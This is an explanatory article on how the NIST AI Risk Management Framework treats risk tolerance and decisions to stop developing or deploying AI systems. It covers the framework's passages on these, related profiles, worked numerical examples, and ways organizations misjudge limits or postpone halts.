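# Misjudged risk tolerance and stop decisions in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

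## What the framework is and where it deals with tolerance and stopping

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce, released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023. NIST wrote it for organizations of every size and sector, from hospitals buying diagnostic tools to companies training language models.

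NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) leaves each organization to decide how much AI risk it is ready to bear, which NIST calls its risk tolerance. NIST also says that development and deployment should stop when a system's risk is unacceptable. It gives no numerical limit for risk tolerance or unacceptable risk. An organization can therefore follow the framework in good faith and still set its tolerance too high or continue with a system it should have stopped.

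### Origin and voluntary status

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The provision, now in title 15 of the U.S. Code (2021), gave NIST's director two years from January 1, 2021 to work with public and private organizations on a "voluntary risk management framework" for trustworthy AI systems, and required periodic updates. Because the statute itself calls the framework voluntary, NIST could not turn it into a binding rule on its own.

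Drafting took 18 months and involved more than 240 organizations from industry, academia, civil society and government, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. NIST issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. It calls the result a "consensus resource". This process probably helps explain why the framework sets no numerical limits. A single limit would have had to suit both a bank's credit model and a hospital's triage software, and been acceptable to several hundred contributors.

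No organization has to adopt the framework, which Federal News Network described as non-binding in its report on the release. NIST's *AI RMF Core* allows organizations that do adopt it to select only some of the recommended outcomes, according to their resources and capabilities. When NIST writes that an organization "should" do something, it is giving advice. Duties from other sources still apply, and NIST tells organizations to follow any existing regulations or professional rules on risk tolerance in their field. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes how some state legislatures have begun to point companies toward the framework.

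Parts of industry value this latitude. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026), a set of slides by the head of NIST's AI standards division, quotes the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric as arguing that letting developers and deployers assess their own risk gives them the flexibility to manage it appropriately. Schneider Electric has an obvious interest in that view because it would be assessing its own risk.

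### The framework, the Playbook and the profiles

The framework has two parts. Part 1 explains what risk is, why AI risk is hard to measure, who the framework is for, and what makes a system trustworthy. Part 2 contains the Core, which sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions.

- **Govern** covers policies, responsibilities and organizational culture, and runs through the other functions.
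- **Map** establishes the context: what a system is for, whom it may affect and what could go wrong. After this work an organization should know enough for an initial go/no-go decision, meaning a decision whether to design, develop or deploy the system at all.
- **Measure** covers testing, evaluation and the tracking of risks over time.
- **Manage** covers the response: which risks to treat first, how to treat them, and what to do when something fails.

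NIST expects most users to begin with Map once governance is in place, and to repeat the cycle as systems and circumstances change. The functions divide into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each with a number such as MAP 1.5. A subcategory describes a result, such as documented risk tolerances, but doesn't prescribe how to achieve it.

The Playbook, NIST's online companion to the framework, suggests actions for carrying out each subcategory. NIST describes it as neither a checklist nor a set of steps to follow in full, and invites organizations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. Profiles adapt the framework to a particular technology or setting. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview lists the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), released on July 26, 2024, and a concept note dated April 7, 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure. NIST still lists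 the Generative AI Profile, although it records that the executive order that had directed its work on generative AI was rescinded on January 20, 2025.

None of these companions turns the framework's advice into a requirement, but some are more specific than others. Anyone who cites "the NIST framework" on tolerance therefore needs to check whether the words come from the framework itself or from an optional suggestion in the Playbook.

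### Risk, risk tolerance and residual risk

NIST defines risk as a composite of the probability that an event occurs and the magnitude of its consequences. It adapted the definition from ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management. Consequences can be good or bad, so NIST calls the possibility of harm "negative risk".

The definition does not fix how the two quantities combine. A common choice is to multiply them:

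expected harm = probability × magnitude

On that formula, a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring 10,000 people scores the same as a system certain to injure 10, because both come to 10 expected injuries. Many people would regard the rare mass injury as worse, and the definition leaves an organization free to give magnitude extra weight. Two organizations could therefore apply the definition correctly and rank the same systems in opposite order, before either had chosen a tolerance. Both would also need usable estimates. NIST concedes that poorly understood AI risks are difficult to measure, and warns that failure to measure a risk does not show whether it is high or low.

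Risk tolerance is an organization's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". NIST adapted this definition from ISO Guide 73, a vocabulary of risk management terms. The framework does not prescribe a tolerance, and NIST expects tolerances to differ between organizations and change over time.

These two definitions fit together awkwardly. NIST counts harm to individuals, groups, communities, society, the environment and the planet when it defines risk, but the tolerance belongs to the organization and serves its objectives. Suppose a lender accepts that its scoring model will wrongly refuse 2 percent of creditworthy applicants. "Readiness to bear the risk" describes the lender, which loses some business, much better than it describes the applicants who are refused loans.

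Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment, which can mean mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting a risk. If safeguards cut the yearly chance of a serious data leak from 10 percent to 2 percent, the residual risk is 2 percent, and that is the figure to compare with the risk tolerance. NIST acknowledges that residual risk directly affects end users and communities, and it wants providers to document this risk so that users know what they face.

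The definition just given comes from Section 1.2.3, but the subcategory MANAGE 1.4 defines negative residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", which can mislead. The organization in the data-leak example partly mitigated the risk, so someone reading MANAGE 1.4 literally might record no residual risk. Section 1.2.3 is the safer guide because mitigation is usually partial. The word "sum" is still a useful reminder that several risks that each fall within an organization's tolerance may together exceed it.

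### The passages on tolerance and stopping

Most of the framework's material on risk tolerance and stopping is in eight passages. The section numbers below are from the PDF; NIST's web version numbers sections 1.2.2 and 1.2.3 as 1.1.2 and 1.1.3.

| Passage | What it contains | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1.2.2 | The definition of risk tolerance, and NIST's statement that it prescribes none | Tolerance |
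| Section 1.2.3 | The stop clause: development and deployment should cease when negative risk is unacceptable. Also the definition of residual risk | Stopping |
| GOVERN 1.3 | The organization has procedures for matching its risk management effort to its tolerance | Tolerance |
| GOVERN 2.3 | Executive leaders take responsibility for decisions about the risks of development and deployment | Both |
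| MAP 1.5 | The organization determines and documents its risk tolerances | Tolerance |
| MEASURE 2.6 | Regular safety evaluation; before deployment, the organization demonstrates that the system is safe, that residual negative risk does not exceed the tolerance, and that the system can fail safely | Both |
| MANAGE 1.1 | The organization determines whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed | Stopping |
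| MANAGE 2.4 | People with assigned responsibility have the means to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose behavior or results do not fit its intended use | Stopping |

The Core entries describe a workable sequence. An organization writes down its risk tolerance (MAP 1.5), compares the system's residual risk with it (MEASURE 2.6), decides whether to go ahead (MANAGE 1.1), and keeps the ability to switch the system off afterwards (MANAGE 2.4). Its executives are responsible for the decisions throughout.

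These passages are less closely connected than their order suggests. The stop clause is in the explanatory text of Part 1, and no subcategory in the Core repeats it. A team that works only from the Core's tables will find the question of whether to proceed in MANAGE 1.1, but not the conditions under which it should stop.

MEASURE 2.6 is the only subcategory that compares residual risk with tolerance, but it covers safety, and the comparison applies to a system about to be deployed. For security, privacy and fairness (MEASURE 2.7, 2.10 and 2.11), NIST recommends that organizations examine the risks and document what they find, without mentioning tolerance. One can read "residual negative risk" in MEASURE 2.6 broadly enough to include all of these, and that is probably the sensible reading. But an organization that reads it narrowly could carefully document a grave privacy risk and never compare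 it with any limit.

MANAGE 2.4 applies to systems that depart from their intended use. Its wording does not cover a system that does exactly what its makers intended but poses a risk above their tolerance, so the case for switching off such a system has to rest on the stop clause or on MANAGE 1.1.

Tolerance also appears in two less prominent entries. MAP 3.2 connects it to the costs of AI errors, including non-monetary costs. MEASURE 1.3 recommends consulting outside experts, users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the more risk an organization tolerates, the less reason it has to consult the people most likely to object that it tolerates too much. GOVERN 1.7 covers how to retire a system safely once someone has decided to stop using it, but does not help with that decision.

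### The state of the revision in December 2026

Version 1.0 is still the current text, as NIST had not published a revision by early December 2026. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published on July 23, recommended that NIST revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", under a heading about free speech and American values. In a briefing of March 27, 2026, NIST (2026) quoted this recommendation and listed a revised framework among its future work. By August 2026, the web version of NIST's *Executive Summary* carried a notice that a revised version of the framework was in progress. NIST planned to update the Playbook only after that revision.

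No "AI RMF 2.0" exists, although several blogs refer to one. IS Partners, a compliance firm that promotes recent NIST guidance as a maturing of the framework, concedes that NIST has released nothing under that name. The number would imply a major revision, since NIST changes the first digit only for those. A minor revision would be version 1.1. Separately from the present revision, NIST expects to review the framework with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028.

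Other recent NIST publications are easy to mistake for the missing revision. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) lists risk tolerance among its keywords, but it is a draft about technology risk across a whole enterprise. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, includes shutting down undesired activity by AI agents and checking containment before work resumes. It too is voluntary and separate from the AI RMF. "Super intelligence" in its title reflects an executive order of September 29, 2026, under which NIST is replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in its communications. A day after the order, NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name.

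Nothing known about the revision directly concerns tolerance or stopping. None of the eight passages in the table mentions misinformation, diversity or climate. The wording on diversity is mainly in GOVERN 3 and MAP 1.2, and the instruction on climate would most likely affect MEASURE 2.12, on the environmental impact of AI. But NIST has not released a draft and may change more than the White House asked. Schlenoff's slides call governance approaches designed for predictive AI "brittle" now that AI agents carry out tasks on their own, though that remark does not name the AI RMF.

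An indirect effect is more likely. GOVERN 3.1 recommends that a diverse team inform decisions about mapping, measuring and managing risk, and it counts diversity of disciplines, experience and expertise as well as demographics. If NIST deletes the whole entry, and not just the demographic part, the framework will give less guidance on who should help set an organization's risk tolerance.

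## Setting a risk tolerance, and how it is misjudged

NIST does not set a risk tolerance, so an organization first has to find out whether its field already has one. If it doesn't, the organization should "define reasonable risk tolerance" itself, according to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the web version of the framework's passages on risk and tolerance.

Existing rules may not cover the AI system an organization needs guidance on. Banks have long had guidance on the risks of faulty models, and the tolerance entries in NIST's Playbook cite one example, the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 of 2011. But the essay *Agent Risk Management* reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, has rescinded its own 2011 model-risk guidance. The replacement leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are novel and changing fast. A bank that wants an AI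 agent to settle customer disputes therefore has plenty of experience to draw on, but it has no model-risk guidance that covers the agent and must decide for itself what is reasonable.

NIST does not define "reasonable", but the word implies that an outsider could challenge the choice, which rules out a limit justified only by convenience. The Playbook entry for MAP 1.5, which the compliance site myctrl.tools reproduces in *MAP-1.5 Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented*, lists financial, operational, safety and wellbeing, business, reputational, and model risks as sources to consider. Only safety and wellbeing clearly concerns people outside the organization, so a team could work through the whole list and still spend most of its time on risks to its employer.

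### Scoring a risk and fixing a maximum

The Playbook's method for comparing risks is under GOVERN 1.3. According to NIST's *Govern*, organizations typically multiply impact by likelihood, or combine the two qualitatively, and then place the result on a scale. The scale may be as simple as red, amber and green, or may rest on simulations or econometric models. NIST suggests using the same scale for every AI system in the organization, so that managers can compare a hiring tool with a customer chatbot. At this stage, the organization uses the score to decide how much risk management each system needs, not whether a risk is acceptable.

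*Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Fergusson, 2023), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, lists NIST's suggested actions for MAP 1.5. One is to identify a "maximum allowable risk tolerance" above which the organization will not deploy a system, or will withdraw it early. This limit applies to a particular setting, so the same language model might have a loose limit for drafting advertisements and a strict one for answering patients. NIST also suggests reviewing "off-label" uses, because staff may start using the advertising tool for something its limit doesn't cover. Finally, it suggests recording the assumptions behind the tolerance and how the organization arrived at the maximum, a record that will often be more informative to an auditor than the limit itself.

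NIST uses the word "tolerance" loosely in these entries. Under GOVERN 1.3 it writes that tolerances "range from negligible to critical", and describes the critical end as risks that can cause irredeemable losses. That scale measures risk rather than willingness to bear it. The phrase "maximum allowable risk tolerance" is also confused, because the maximum allowable risk is the tolerance. If one department writes "risk tolerance: high" on a form to flag a dangerous system, another may read it as permission to go ahead. Recording the assessed risk and the limit in separate fields would prevent this.

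### When an organization cannot specify a tolerance

NIST concedes that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" to reducing AI's negative risks in some contexts if the difficulties of specifying tolerances remain unresolved. An organization without a risk tolerance can still test a system and list its hazards, but it cannot say whether the residual risk is too high because it has nothing to compare that risk with.

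NIST does not say what an organization in this position should do, and someone could use the sentence as an excuse to set the framework aside and deploy anyway. For systems whose risks are prohibitively difficult to map, the Playbook entry, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, says a "no-go" decision "may be considered". The case for holding back seems at least as strong when an organization understands the risks but cannot say how much risk it should accept. However, the Playbook's advice is weak, and it addresses unknown risks rather than a missing risk tolerance.

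### What the Berkeley profile adds

A limit tied to one setting is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because people use it in so many ways. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, is a profile of the framework for developers of these models. Its minimum expectations include unacceptable-risk thresholds, which are limits fixed in advance, in numbers or words, above which a developer does not develop or deploy a system.

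Barrett and colleagues want the threshold to reflect "broadly recognized notions of unacceptable risks" to users, affected communities, society and the planet, not only the developer's own tolerance. This partly fixes the mismatch in NIST's definitions, under which harm can fall on anyone but the tolerance belongs to the organization. It leaves open how a developer should find out what society considers unacceptable. The profile cites a G7 code of conduct, but that code itself uses general terms such as "substantial risks".

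The profile also recommends that developers consider a "margin of safety" between the worst plausible failure and the threshold. The recommendation applies to models that may have unknown emergent properties, meaning abilities or behaviors that nobody designed and developers may discover only after training. If a developer's threshold is $1 billion in harm and its worst plausible estimate is $900 million, the model passes, but if the estimate is modestly too low, the actual harm could exceed the threshold. The profile does not recommend a size for the margin, and a developer that can barely estimate the worst case will struggle to choose one.

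In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, written while NIST was still drafting the framework, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) suggested only that developers "consider" thresholds against catastrophic outcomes. The 2025 profile recommends thresholds and extends them to significant and severe outcomes. Both versions cover risks with a "substantial probability" of such outcomes, but neither gives a figure for "substantial", so on a literal reading a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe might be allowed.

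Version 1.1, from January 2025, appears to be the latest edition for general-purpose models. The center published a companion profile for AI agents in February 2026. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile recommends automatic shutdowns when an agent crosses a risk threshold, which helps only if the threshold is well chosen.

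The Berkeley group also applied version 1.0 of its guidance to GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023). They rated fulfillment of each step as high, medium or low, or as unclear where they found too little information. Setting thresholds was one of the nine minimum practices. Because the group worked after the fact and only from public information, the ratings are better evidence of what developers disclosed than of the limits they used internally.

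### Two risks with the same score

A score can mislead an organization that has followed the procedure. In a hypothetical example, a firm's AI system carries two risks, A and B, and the firm can lose at most $1 billion before going bankrupt.

| Illustrative figures | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harm if it happens | $1 million | $10 billion |
| Score, counting all harm | $100,000 a year | $100,000 a year |
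| Most the firm itself can lose | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Score, counting only the firm's losses | $100,000 a year | $10,000 a year |

The two risks are equal under the formula in GOVERN 1.3. If the firm counts only its own losses, B appears to be a tenth the size of A, although it is as dangerous as before. Suppose the firm's limit is $50,000 a year for any single risk. Both risks exceed that limit when all harm is counted, but B falls within it when only the firm's losses are. The firm will then work on the million-dollar problem and accept the ten-billion-dollar one.

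The missing $90,000 a year is expected harm to other people. In their 2022 guidance, Barrett and colleagues warn against looking only at consequences to the organization, and argue that large harms to society tend to hurt the organization too, through lost sales, damaged reputation and legal liability. That argument is good for moderate harms but fails for the largest ones, because a firm bankrupted by $1 billion in damage would lose no more if the damage were $10 billion.

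This error is fairly easy to spot in a firm's records. Either the impact column lists revenue, fines and reputation but not injuries or other people's losses, or the figures are capped at the firm's capital or insurance cover. Ordinary business practice encourages this error. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a bulletin on its draft guidance for technology risk across an enterprise, promotes describing risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms" so that executives can compare them with other business risks. That is sensible for budgeting, but an organization that copies the same figures into its AI risk assessment may leave out most of the harm.

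### Averaging away rare disasters

A and B are still tied at $100,000 after the firm counts everyone's losses, unless it gives extra weight to magnitude, as NIST's definition of risk allows. An insurer with thousands of unrelated risks can treat A and B alike because its losses even out over time. That reasoning is harder to accept when the large loss involves deaths or irreversible damage.

Even someone who is content to compare averages has a problem with B, because experience will not correct the estimate. A has about a 65 percent chance of happening at least once in ten years, so the firm will gradually learn whether 10 percent was right. The chance that B does not happen in ten years is 99.99 percent if its yearly chance is 1 in 100,000, and still 99.9 percent if its yearly chance is 1 in 10,000. The firm's record would look the same in both cases, although in the second the true score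 is $1 million, ten times what the firm wrote down.

A color scale can hide the difference. If the top impact band starts at $500,000, A and B both fall into it, and B may then be rated green and A amber because B is less likely. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding numerical estimates, for example of fatalities, which can reveal which scenarios would do orders of magnitude more harm. They also advise organizations not to concentrate on the most likely scenarios or ignore extreme "Black Swan" events and scenarios whose size or probability nobody can measure yet.

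Reviewers should therefore be suspicious of an assessment that gives a single total without a worst case, or that screens out every risk below a certain likelihood. One remedy is a separate limit for large harms. If the firm also capped the yearly chance of harm above $1 billion at 1 in 1,000,000, A would be unaffected and B would exceed the limit tenfold.

### Setting the limit after seeing the results

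A limit does little to constrain an organization that chooses it after seeing the test results. A hospital might decide that its triage software may miss no more than 1 percent of emergencies. If testing then shows that it misses 3 percent, the hospital could raise the limit to 4 percent, and its final paperwork would describe the software as within tolerance.

The Playbook can unintentionally encourage organizations to adjust their risk tolerance to fit test results. Under GOVERN 1.3, NIST suggests documenting how "system performance metrics inform risk tolerance decisions". The sensible reading is that metrics help an organization judge whether a system is within its tolerance, but taken literally, the wording means that test results help set the tolerance. NIST also suggests that policies acknowledge that risk tolerance may change over a system's lifecycle. That is true, but an organization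 could easily use it to explain a change made only to keep a system within tolerance.

Some late changes to the limit are justified. The hospital might learn that its nurses miss 6 percent of emergencies without the software, in which case insisting on 1 percent could lead to more deaths. A useful check is whether the reason for the change would still hold if the software had passed. The nurses' error rate would, unlike a launch date. The warning signs in the records are a limit dated after the test report, a missing earlier version, or a new limit just above the measured result.

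In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve AI companies' published safety policies and found that some commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification. They note that when a company doesn't publish a log of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change is a legitimate adjustment or a retreat from the commitment.

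### Limits too vague to exceed

An organization can word its risk tolerance so loosely that no result would breach it, and so never have to move the limit. In the review by Stelling and colleagues, Meta scored highest of the twelve companies on defining a risk tolerance, at 22 percent. Many thresholds used terms such as "severe", "acceptable" or "meaningful uplift" without tying them to anything measurable. Google DeepMind, for instance, based its critical capability levels on a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase. No company documented a process for setting its tolerance.

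The scores warrant some caution. The reviewers work at SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI risk management, and one of them helped write the standard they used, which draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They also graded written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. But the finding about wording does not depend on the scores, since anyone can check the policies for a number.

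A numerical risk limit can still be incomplete. In the versions that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, xAI set a threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These definitions are much clearer than "severe" alone, but they give only the size of the harm, and no company combined severity with probability. For the invented firm, risk B would exceed a limit of $1 billion in harm if any chance of such harm counts as a breach, but that reading would probably forbid most powerful systems. If only actual harm counts, the firm stays within its limit until the disaster has happened. A usable limit has to include the probability, such as 1 in 1,000,000 a year, and specify what evidence would show that a system had exceeded it.

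## Deciding whether to stop, and how the decision goes wrong

The framework's main advice on when to halt a system is the stop clause in section 1.2.3. NIST writes that if a system's negative risk is unacceptable, the organization should stop developing and deploying it "in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". Its examples of unacceptable risk are significant harm that is about to happen, severe harm that is already happening, and catastrophic risk.

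### What the stop clause covers

The examples call for different kinds of evidence. For severe harm that is already happening, an organization only needs someone to notice and report it. Imminent harm requires a short-range prediction, such as that a faulty dosing tool will reach patients on Monday. Catastrophic risk is harder to judge, because the clause applies whenever the risk is present, however unlikely the catastrophe. The organization has to set its own probability threshold, as it does for a limit that gives only the size of a harm, or the clause would rule out most powerful systems.

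NIST also does not define "significant", "severe" or "catastrophic" in the clause. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), a letter from five researchers, points to an older NIST guide on risk assessment, SP 800-30. That guide's impact scale has criteria for a "catastrophic adverse effect" on individuals, organizations or society. Adopting the scale would at least keep two departments from using "catastrophic" to mean different things.

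The clause does not mention tolerance, so it is unclear whether "unacceptable" means "above the organization's own limit". A firm with a very high tolerance might let severe harm continue, yet NIST lists that situation as unacceptable. The most sensible reading is probably that any risk above the tolerance is unacceptable, and that the three listed situations are unacceptable whatever the tolerance.

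The clause covers development as well as deployment, so a company that withdraws a product but keeps training a successor with the same fault has only partly followed NIST's advice.

The framework calls for stopping "in a safe manner" because switching a system off can itself do harm. In the Playbook entry for GOVERN 1.7, NIST warns against "irregular or indiscriminate termination", which can disrupt dependent systems or destroy records that investigators will need. A hospital that turns off its triage software at midnight without calling in more nurses may hurt patients. But an organization can also use the phrase to excuse delay, since it can always spend another month planning a safe shutdown. It can guard against this by preparing the fallback before launch and setting a deadline for switching to it.

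### How NIST changed the wording

In the initial draft of March 2022, NIST wrote that when a system presents unacceptable risks, the question becomes whether anyone should build or deploy it "at all", rather than how to manage the risks better. That passage contained no instruction to stop, but NIST included one in the risk tolerance section of the second draft, released on August 18, 2022. For version 1.0, NIST moved the instruction to the section on prioritization and changed several terms. The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 reuses some of the language.

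| | August 2022 draft | Version 1.0 | Generative AI Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases covered | "Some cases" of "the highest risk" | Cases of "unacceptable negative risk levels" | "Unacceptable negative risk" |
| Imminent harm | "Negative impacts" | "Significant negative impacts" | "Significant negative impacts" |
| Largest risks | "Catastrophic risks are present" | "Catastrophic risks are present" | "Large-scale risks could occur" |
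| Advice | Cease development and deployment | Cease development and deployment | Reevaluate tolerances; plan a halt |
| Condition for resuming | Risks can be "sufficiently mitigated" | Risks can be "sufficiently managed" | None given |

The phrase "some cases" in the August sentence let any organization argue that its own case was not among them. "Highest risk" was also a poor test, because every organization has a highest-risk system, even if all its systems are as harmless as a spelling checker, and an organization with ten dangerous systems might have stopped only the worst. Its replacement, "unacceptable", implies a comparison with a limit. On the whole NIST strengthened the grounds for stopping, although adding "significant" made the test for imminent harm harder to meet. UC Berkeley's researchers had asked NIST to keep the August sentence, arguing that there was broad agreement on giving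 such cases priority.

NIST moved the other way on resuming, since "managed" is a looser word than "mitigated".

### Resuming by accepting the risk

MANAGE 1.3 lists accepting a risk as one of four responses. If "managed" covers all four, a firm could halt a system, have an executive sign a form accepting the risk, and resume two days later with the system unchanged. The August wording would have ruled that out. NIST does not define "managed" in the clause, so version 1.0 can be read as allowing this or not.

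The permissive reading looks weaker. A risk that the firm may properly accept was not unacceptable to begin with. Accepting a risk also doesn't reduce it. The Playbook, in NIST's *Manage*, counts accepted and transferred risks as residual risk, which MEASURE 2.6 compares with the tolerance, so a system that was over the limit before the executive signed is still over it afterwards. Insurance, which transfers a risk, may protect the firm's finances but leaves other people just as likely to be hurt.

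The new word, "managed", also has an innocent explanation. A firm that removes the medical-advice feature that made its chatbot dangerous has avoided the risk rather than mitigated it, and "managed" clearly allows that firm to resume.

A firm can still get around the requirement to stop until risks "can be sufficiently managed" by raising its risk tolerance to fit the system, so an auditor reviewing a restart should check whether the firm changed the system or the limit. Read literally, "can be" might also let a firm resume once a fix exists, before installing it. NIST suggests setting criteria for redeploying updated components and decommissioning those that cannot meet them. If the firm writes those criteria before it starts on the fix, "sufficiently" has a definite meaning.

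### The plan to halt generative AI

NIST's Generative AI Profile suggests that organizations "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system that poses unacceptable negative risk (action GV-1.3-007, under GOVERN 1.3). It also suggests that, before developing highly capable models, they write a test plan and response policy covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and offensive cyber capabilities (GV-1.3-003).

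The profile gives its version of the three examples in GV-1.3-006. "Large-scale risks could occur" is broader than the framework's wording, because a large-scale harm need not be a catastrophe and "could occur" includes risks that have not yet appeared. However, the profile attaches a milder action, which is for the organization to reevaluate its tolerances to account for such risks. This phrasing does support the view that some risks are unacceptable whatever an organization's current tolerance, since otherwise the organization would have nothing to account for.

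An organization can plan in advance who will order the stop and what will replace the system. The profile gives no separate trigger for that plan, so the organization still has to rely on the stop clause to determine when to carry it out.

### The first go/no-go decision

The first chance to stop is the initial go/no-go decision after the Map function, usually before any test results. In the Playbook, NIST's *Map* suggests looking for alternatives that do not use AI and says organizations can "feel confident" in avoiding a risk that outweighs the system's advantages. Stopping is easiest at this stage because the organization has spent little and nobody depends on the system.

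A team may mistakenly treat this early approval as permanent. If a bank approved a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours, that approval does not cover a later version that moves money. The organization should revisit the go/no-go decision whenever it repeats the mapping.

### When the estimate is uncertain

MEASURE 2.6 calls for comparing residual risk with risk tolerance before deployment. NIST added this comparison late; the matching entry in its August 2022 draft did not mention tolerance. That entry also referred to a "deployed product", and UC Berkeley researchers feared this wording would suggest that safety testing could wait until after release. Version 1.0 refers to the system "to be deployed".

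The comparison is simple only when the estimate is precise. Suppose a firm will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its system causes a major accident. Its engineers estimate the chance at 3 in 100,000, but warn that the true figure could be ten times higher, which would exceed the firm's limit.

| Illustrative figures | Chance per year | Compared with the limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
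| Limit | 10 in 100,000 | | |
| Central estimate | 3 in 100,000 | 30% of the limit | Go |
| Upper bound | 30 in 100,000 | Three times the limit | Stop |

NIST recommends that testing include "measures of uncertainty", but does not specify which figure to compare with the tolerance. A firm that reports only the central estimate can therefore approve the system without breaking any explicit rule. As a compromise, the firm could average the two figures, weighting each by how likely the engineers think it is. If they give the higher figure a 20 percent chance, the average is 8.4 in 100,000 and the system passes. Above about 26 percent, the average exceeds the tolerance.

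The wording of MEASURE 2.6 supports using the upper bound, at least for severe harms. The organization must have "demonstrated" that the system is safe, and it has hardly done so if its own range of error extends to three times the limit. Resolving the uncertainty through experience would be slow. If each installed copy carries the risk independently, the firm would need about 30,000 accident-free copy-years, or 1,000 copies running for 30 years, to be 95 percent confident that the chance is below 1 in 10,000.

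As with the limit itself, the firm should choose which figure to use before seeing the results.

### The cost of a wrong decision

A firm that uses the upper bound will sometimes stop a safe system. To see whether that is worth it, suppose the accident would cause $10 billion in damage, the firm plans to run the system for five years, and a three-month pause for better tests would cost the firm and its customers $2 million.

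The expected damage over five years is $1.5 million if the central estimate is right, which would make the pause a waste of money, and $15 million if the upper bound is right. Assuming the tests would reveal the problem and the firm could then fix it cheaply, the pause is worth its $2 million cost once the chance that the upper bound is right exceeds about 13 percent. The firm may judge this differently, because it bears much of that cost while other people would suffer most of the damage.

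A firm can also end a mistaken pause, but it may be unable to undo an accident caused by continuing. Pausing can still be the riskier choice, for example when a hospital's nurses miss more emergencies than its triage software does. A pause is also less useful without a plan to learn from it, because the organization will face the same decision with the same evidence three months later.

### Whether to proceed, and when to withdraw

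For MANAGE 1.1, the decision whether to proceed, NIST describes weighing the system's negative risks against its benefits, which differs from checking whether a risk exceeds a limit. A fraud detector that saves a bank $50 million a year may seem well worth a privacy risk above the bank's tolerance, and if the bank only weighs risks against benefits, it will proceed. The bank has to check the risk against its tolerance first. It can then weigh risks against benefits to reject systems that are within tolerance but not worth having.

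A system can pass both tests and become unacceptable later. MANAGE 2.3 covers the response to previously unknown risks. Under MANAGE 2.4, the Playbook gives five conditions in which withdrawal "may be necessary":

- The system reaches the end of its lifetime.
- Its risks exceed the tolerance thresholds.
- The organization lacks the capacity to mitigate the risks adequately.
- The mitigation it could carry out would not meet legal, regulatory or other standards.
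- Monitoring detects an impending risk that the organization cannot mitigate in time.

MANAGE 2.4 applies only to systems that depart from their intended use, and the condition about exceeding tolerance helps fill that gap. The Playbook's advice varies in firmness, however. The wording "may be necessary" lets an organization keep the system running while it debates what to do, but NIST's suggestion under MANAGE 2.3 is simply "Decommission systems that exceed risk tolerances." Since NIST allows for temporary as well as permanent removal, an organization can follow both by taking the system out of service first and then deciding whether to make the removal permanent.

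NIST also wants monitoring to include thresholds for deactivation. Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade gave an example of a threshold in notes on the March 2022 draft, which NIST published. A company could start a review when 20 customers in a day give up on its chatbot and ask for a human. The threshold for switching the chatbot off would be higher. If crossing that one also leads only to a review, the company has no real deactivation threshold.

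### Who makes the decision

Under GOVERN 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and the Playbook suggests that they also declare risk tolerances. BSA, a software industry group, had asked NIST to give executives a role in go/no-go decisions on high-risk systems. GOVERN 2.3 does not mention them in version 1.0 of the framework, so an executive could be responsible for a go/no-go decision that someone else made.

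Whoever decides whether to stop probably has an interest in the outcome. The Playbook entry for MAP 1.5 advises that go/no-go decisions take account of stakeholders' feedback but "remain independent from stakeholders' vested financial or reputational interests". NIST may have meant mainly outside stakeholders, but the advice makes little sense if it exempts executives whose pay depends on the launch. The decision can't be fully independent when those executives run the company.

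The Playbook offers partial remedies. Under GOVERN 2.1, NIST suggests managing testing separately from development, and describes testers reporting through the risk function or directly to executives. It says this may help counter groupthink and the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue a project because of what has already been put into it. Under GOVERN 1.7, it suggests recording who will receive concerns about a system and whether they have "authority to modify, limit, or stop" its use.

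One way to combine these suggestions is to have the testers decide whether the risk exceeds the limit, and to require executives who overrule them to give written reasons to a board committee. The executives could still proceed, but they could not present their decision as a technical finding.

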